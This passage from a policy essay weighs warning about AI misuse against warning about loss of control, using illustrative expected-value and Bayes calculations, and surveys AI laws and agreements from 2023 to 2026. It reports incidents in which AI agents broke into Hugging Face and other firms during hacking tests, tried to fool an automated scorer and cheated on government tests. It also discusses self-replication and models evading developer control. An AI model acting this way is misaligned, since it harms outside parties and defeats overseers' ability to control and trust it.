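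This defense is fairly convincing about slowing a race, but less so about preventing loss of control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly concludes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides but is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left. If somebody uses the time for alignment, though, delay is still useful to people who fear loss of control.

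Verification is in some ways easier for AI than for warheads. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to hide underground, so inspectors could count them and check where the chips are. Research progress is harder to verify. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025), a political scientist, imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud computing project and mistaking it for a bid for superintelligence. They could also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had needed much less computing power than competing American models.

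Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. An inspector who confirmed that a data center held 100,000 chips would still not know whether the system running on them would obey its owners. An inspection of a model can also go out of date faster than an inspection of a warhead, because developers can make the model considerably more capable after its main training is over.

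A nuclear test ban makes it hard for a state to be confident in a new type of warhead, and other states can detect an explosion from far away. Banning tests of AI systems would be a mistake, because people test them to find out whether they are dangerous. A ban should instead apply to the training run that creates the new capability. Governments should also regulate how companies carry out the tests, since the July tests harmed an outside company and tests on an isolated computer would not have.

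MIRI's own proposal combines parts of several of these tools. It would draw the red line earlier, at advanced chip factories or at the concentration of chips in data centers, where outsiders can see the activity and intervene before anyone has trained the system. This works whether the danger comes from people misusing the AI or from the AI itself. MIRI acknowledges that the proposal would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

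### When the less persuasive warning does more good

An advocate could accept all this and still talk about misuse, because a well-designed law is no help if nobody passes it. A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the reasoning:

expected benefit = chance that the audience acts × cut in loss-of-control risk if it does

Suppose a warning about misuse has a 50% chance of leading to a law that would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth. Suppose also that a warning about autonomous AI has only a 25% chance of leading to a law, but that law would cut the same risk by half.

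Misuse framing: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

Autonomous-AI framing: 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125

The misuse framing does worse, even though the audience is twice as likely to act on it. For the two framings to do equally well, the audience would have to be 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 times as likely to act on the misuse framing, which means a chance of 0.625 instead of 0.5.

The 0.2 comes entirely from spillover. If better drafting raised it to 0.25, the break-even ratio would fall to 2 and the framings would tie. At 0.3, the misuse framing would win by 0.15 to 0.125. But if the law contained only filters and customer checks and cut the risk by 0.05, the ratio would rise to 10, and the misuse framing would lose even if the law were certain to pass.

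Spillover can also come later. Suppose legislators who pass the misuse law have a one in five chance of later strengthening it enough to cut the risk by 0.5. The average cut is then 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.26, and the misuse framing comes out narrowly ahead, by 0.13 to 0.125. It stays ahead as long as that chance is better than one in six. But legislators might instead decide after the first law that they have dealt with AI, and vote down a stronger law they would otherwise have passed.

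The model also leaves out how much a misuse law would reduce misuse itself. The imaginary advocate who put the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent and of an AI-made plague at 3 percent would want to count both. With the original numbers, warning about misuse reduces the chance of a takeover by an average of 2 percentage points, and warning about autonomous AI by 2.5. Suppose the misuse law would also halve the chance of a plague, while the other law would cut it by a tenth. Adding the average reduction in plague risk brings the totals to 2.75 points for misuse and about 2.58 for autonomous AI, so the order changes again.

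She could also mention both dangers. If spending a minute on loss of control lowered the chance of a law from 0.5 to 0.4 but raised the law's cut in risk from 0.2 to 0.35, the expected benefit would be 0.14, more than either warning alone achieves in the original example.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and people who disagree about framing would estimate them very differently. Soares would put the spillover from a misuse law close to zero, and then almost no advantage in persuasion would be large enough to make up for it. Someone who would be content with safety tests that cover both dangers might put it close to 0.5, and then the better framing is the one that persuades more people.

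## What laws and agreements have covered since 2023

Most of the main laws and agreements since 2023 cover both misuse, such as weapons and hacking, and AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Several did so before any AI agent was publicly known to have broken out of a test. This counts against Soares's worry that talking about terrorists steers lawmakers away from loss of control, but the worry has more support in what the texts require companies to do.

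| Text and status | Misuse | AI outside human control | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023; revoked January 2025 | "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make weapons | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Report training plans and test results, for both dangers |
| California's SB 1047; vetoed September 2024 | Weapons that cause mass casualties, and cyberattacks | A model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Reasonable care, outside audits and the ability to shut models down |
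| California's SB 53; took effect January 2026 | "expert-level assistance" with weapons | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act; signed December 2025, with a start date of January 1, 2027 | Weapons that kill or injure many people | Crimes by a model with "no meaningful human intervention" (text of June 2025) | Publish safety plans, and report incidents within 72 hours |
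| EU code of practice, July 2025; voluntary, but supports a binding law | Weapons and "cyber offence" | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Assess and reduce each risk, and report serious incidents |
| Renaming of the British institute, February 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse | Not among the examples announced | None for companies |
| Renaming of the American institute, June 2025 | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Only covert behavior in foreign systems | None; companies agree to tests voluntarily |
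| White House accord, September 2026; voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Monitoring of alignment, and no unintended hacking | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight |
| Britain's call, November 2026; no law yet | Not its main subject | "humans must remain in control of AI" | None yet |

### Both dangers from the start

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 came three months after Dario Amodei warned senators about biological weapons. It applied to "dual-use foundation models", very capable general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gave the examples that a model might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", a danger missing from the headlines about Amodei's testimony.

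In the same week, governments meeting at Bletchley Park issued a declaration that warned of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It had 28 signatories, according to MeriTalk, a publication that covers government technology.

Under Biden's order, companies had to tell the government what they planned to train, how they protected model weights and what their safety tests had found. Until official guidance on testing existed, they also had to report any tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find software flaws or copy itself. These duties covered the two dangers about equally, but the order also included measures that dealt only with misuse. It required agencies to fund biological research only if the researchers bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened orders. It also called for rules that would make American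 cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The order had no comparable measure dealing only with loss of control. This supports Soares to some extent, though the reason may simply be that officials already had a scheme for screening DNA and nothing similar for alignment.

The order went beyond both warnings, and its official text on GovInfo includes promises to enforce consumer protection law against fraud, unintended bias and infringements of privacy. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In July, he released a replacement plan and three orders, which are summarized in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The orders dealt with ideological neutrality in the models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centers, and exports of American AI. None of them is mainly about terrorists or systems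 escaping control.

### Duties aimed at the system itself

The states and the European Union went further than Biden had. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. An AI model might cause such harm by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

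Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. It must cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developers must also regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use. A legislator concerned only with terrorists would probably not have included these rules on internal use, which also apply at the stage when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

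The law has two weaknesses. A company writes its own framework, so it can comply by following a lax one. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, which the Hugging Face attack did not. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that this significantly increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, but the test was not designed to make them escape. They were also trying to fool an automated scorer rather than a person. A lawyer could therefore argue either side of whether the attack, the most famous incident the law might have covered, was reportable.

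New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments dropped the ban on release and brought the law close to California's, though New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Both versions covered misuse and autonomous AI, so the amendments weakened protection against both dangers.

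The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the fullest description of autonomous AI. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. The code's security rules also treat a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, so companies that follow the code have to protect a model's weights from the model itself as well as from outsiders.

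Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act binds the developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign, and signing is the simplest way for them to show that they comply. The Act's timetable allows the European Commission to begin fining these developers in August 2026. Neither the code nor the state laws let officials forbid a training run. Someone who wants safety tests can be fairly pleased with these texts, but Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, would see little in them that stops a company from building superintelligence.

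### The argument over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used very large amounts of computing power. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, such as mass casualties (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). They would also have needed a written safety plan, yearly outside audits and a way to shut down the models they controlled. Michigan Public (2024) called the shutdown mechanism a "kill switch" for systems that were "misused or went rogue", so at least one news report presented the bill as a response to both dangers.

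The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin in August 2024. Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatens extinction, and to write rules strong enough to prevent it. The bill's opening findings mentioned systems not "properly subject to human controls", but the dangers they described were weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares recalls that the first drafts had only "the faintest of teeth" and that the legislature soon removed them. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, thought the veto proved Soares's advice "dead wrong". The friend said the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker.

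Soares drew the opposite lesson, arguing that politicians who didn't know the bill was about extinction saw it as an attempt to regulate an ordinary young industry, perhaps for the benefit of the largest companies. But he relied on the remarks by Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, federal politicians who had no say over the bill, so his evidence shows more about opinion in Washington than in Sacramento.

Governor Newsom's main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". The governor also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Newsom wanted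 rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had already signed.

Newsom doesn't mention extinction in the message, but he agrees with Wiener that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also calls for "severe consequences for bad actors", without making clear whether he means criminals or careless companies.

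These reasons don't fit either theory very well. A slightly weaker bill would still have covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. A plainer warning about extinction would not have fixed these problems either, and might have made it harder to satisfy a governor who asked for evidence of known risks. Soares could reply that Newsom thought the risks unproven because nobody had made the full case, and nothing in Newsom's message shows otherwise.

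Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may also not be his real ones. Senator Wiener's office pointed out that the veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz's annotated copy of the message, adds that the bill mostly required companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Newsom's description of stringent standards doesn't fit this well, and a governor looking for a respectable reason to side with the industry might have written the same message.

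Even a perfectly candid message would leave a more basic problem, which is that both theories predicted a veto. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an event should change the odds between two theories:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the event if Soares is right ÷ chance of the event if the drafter is right)

Suppose a veto was 70 percent likely under Soares's theory, because politicians would not see why the bill mattered, and also 70 percent likely under the drafter's theory, because the bill was a little too strong. The veto then shouldn't change anyone's mind about which theory is right, since it was equally likely under both. Soares acknowledges that he and his friend each saw the evidence as fitting what they already believed.

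They would have learned more from a bill that imposed the same duties and included a plain statement about extinction. If Soares had given that bill a 50 percent chance of becoming law and the drafter had given it 10 percent, its signing would have multiplied the odds in Soares's favor by five. Nobody tried this in 2024, and it can't be tried now under the same conditions.

Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law left out the shutdown requirement, the outside audits and the duty of reasonable care, as the drafter's theory would recommend. But its wording about autonomous AI was blunter. SB 1047 described a model acting with limited supervision, while SB 53 referred to models that evade control and deceive their developers. Neither bill mentioned extinction. The comparison suggests that strong duties were a bigger obstacle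 than frank wording, which is encouraging for people who want to speak about loss of control, unless they also want strong duties.

Any of three other factors could have helped SB 53, regardless of what it said about control. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, which gave SB 53 a source of authority that the first bill had lacked. The US Senate had also rejected a ban on state AI laws, and Congress had still not passed a law of its own.

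### What the renamed institutes did

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes after the Bletchley summit, and both dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February. According to the announcement, it would study how people could use AI to "develop chemical and biological weapons", carry out cyberattacks and commit fraud or child abuse. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. To an advocate worried about steering AI, this looked like an official decision to treat AI risk as misuse.

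The institute's research did not follow the announcement closely. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of 65 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. Models could already do some of the steps, such as renting computers from a cloud company, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some providers carry out. Governments usually propose such checks to keep out criminals, so this is a small example of a measure against misuse that also hinders autonomous AI.

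That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under control, which began with £15 million from the government and its partners. A year later its own hacking test led it to investigate why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. The British institute's name therefore doesn't describe its work well, and the name change appears to have reduced its work on bias more than on any other subject.

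The United States made a bigger change in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given were all forms of misuse. It would also look for backdoors and other covert behavior in foreign AI systems, so it could look for AI that hides what it is doing, but mainly on the assumption that a hostile government was responsible.

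The center's early work matched the announcement more closely. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on the most secure of these models were, on average, 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That finding concerns misuse and competition with China. But the center also reported cases of agents cheating on the center's tests. When it asked the public in January 2026 how to make agents secure, it included the risk that an agent pursues the wrong objective with no attacker involved. These few publications don't show how either institute divided its money, and they may not represent its work as a whole.

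The White House plan of July 2025 also recommended investing in AI interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and control methods, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot safely use systems whose behavior they can't predict. An official can therefore support research that helps prevent loss of control without believing that AI might take over or thinking much about terrorist misuse.

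### The accord and its deadlines

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the title isn't a victory for the autonomous-AI framing, even though it sounds like MIRI's language.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that companies that signed the accord should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects the accord's sentence on hacking to that summer's disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety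 accord*, describes the same sentence as a call for systems that block models from launching cyberattacks, which could equally mean attacks ordered by a criminal. Companies deciding how to comply could also interpret the sentence in different ways.

An internal team also makes sure that these controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports. These controls and checks apply to both misuse and autonomous AI. The accord is not law, though Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

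The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the companies agreed on with the administration's AI task force in December. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could spend most of its time on filters for biology questions, where tests are well established, and very little on alignment without breaking any promise.

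It is even harder to tell what the government's own tests cover. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the June order, because the process was confidential. Until the framework is public, outsiders can't know whether officials check for a model that evades its developer's control or only for one that helps hackers. The secrecy also matters for internal deployment. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases.

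Britain listed crimes when it announced its institute's new name, but in November 2026 it put the danger of autonomous AI first. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin improving itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. His appeal is the clearest adoption of the autonomous-AI framing by any of these governments, but so far it imposes no obligations. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

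### Lobbying, China and the incidents

Much of what governments have done or failed to do about AI since 2023 can be explained by things other than how well advocates made their case, though advocates like to think that governments listened to them, or failed to act because other advocates explained things badly.

Lobbying is the most obvious explanation for California's veto. The bill's opponents included much of Silicon Valley and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Pelosi thanked the governor for helping small entrepreneurs and academics, "not big tech", to lead the field. Newsom boasted in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. New York's governor would not sign that state's bill until its ban on release was removed. In both states, the texts continued to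 mention AI acting without supervision while the duties became weaker. We would expect this if companies cared more about cost and liability than about a list of dangers. An advocate can therefore win the argument about framing and still get a weak law.

Competition with China explains much of what happened in Washington in 2025. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reports that the July plan made winning the AI race a matter of national security. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House science adviser recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". When asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese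 AI. Soares's friends took this as a bad sign, but Soares was pleased that Vance was considering the real issue. Either way, Vance had understood the warning about control, and a clearer one would not have removed the worry about China.

The race also affected international declarations. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 emphasized security, voluntary industry-led measures, and innovation, whereas the Bletchley declaration had concentrated on safety and access. MeriTalk notes that this emphasis matched the Trump administration's position.

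Seven months later the same administration published an accord that named alignment. The race with China and the companies' lobbying were still going on, but the summer's break-ins had happened in between, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to them. The June order also came after a warning about a specific model. In May 2026, when the White House was considering whether to oversee tests of new models, the Future of Life Institute called Anthropic's Mythos model "a wakeup call" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Officials seem to have worried about misuse after a model appeared that could help hackers, and about control after models broke into companies by themselves. The timing of the order and the accord fits these incidents better than it fits any change in how advocates spoke, though it doesn't prove that the incidents caused either one.

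OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, and the company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the attack to argue for stronger alignment and monitoring across the industry. But the paper's subtitle is about "empowering cyber defenders", and it gives a lot of attention to malicious people who steal credentials and exploit software flaws. An example of autonomous AI thus helped make the case for defenses against misuse, which is close to the opposite of the steering that Soares fears.

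Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration, the EU code and SB 53 all named AI outside human control before the summer of 2026, so none of this explains why they did. Officials then had experiments and arguments to go on, but no such attack. Advocates and researchers who feared loss of control must have had some influence. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, for example, and the bill's provisions about unsupervised models are what one would expect from such a sponsor. Drafters can also include a danger that a bill's supporters seldom mention in public, which may be why many of the speeches were mostly about misuse while the definitions also covered AI outside human control.

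Advocates may also have affected the later texts by influencing how officials understood the break-ins. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the AI safety community largely saw the break-ins as a crisis for alignment, and present their own view as a middle ground between that community and cybersecurity specialists. A government that had heard only from the specialists could have asked the companies only for better-isolated tests. The accord also has the companies monitor alignment, a term that safety researchers had spent years explaining. But the six companies that signed the accord use the term too, and may have suggested it.
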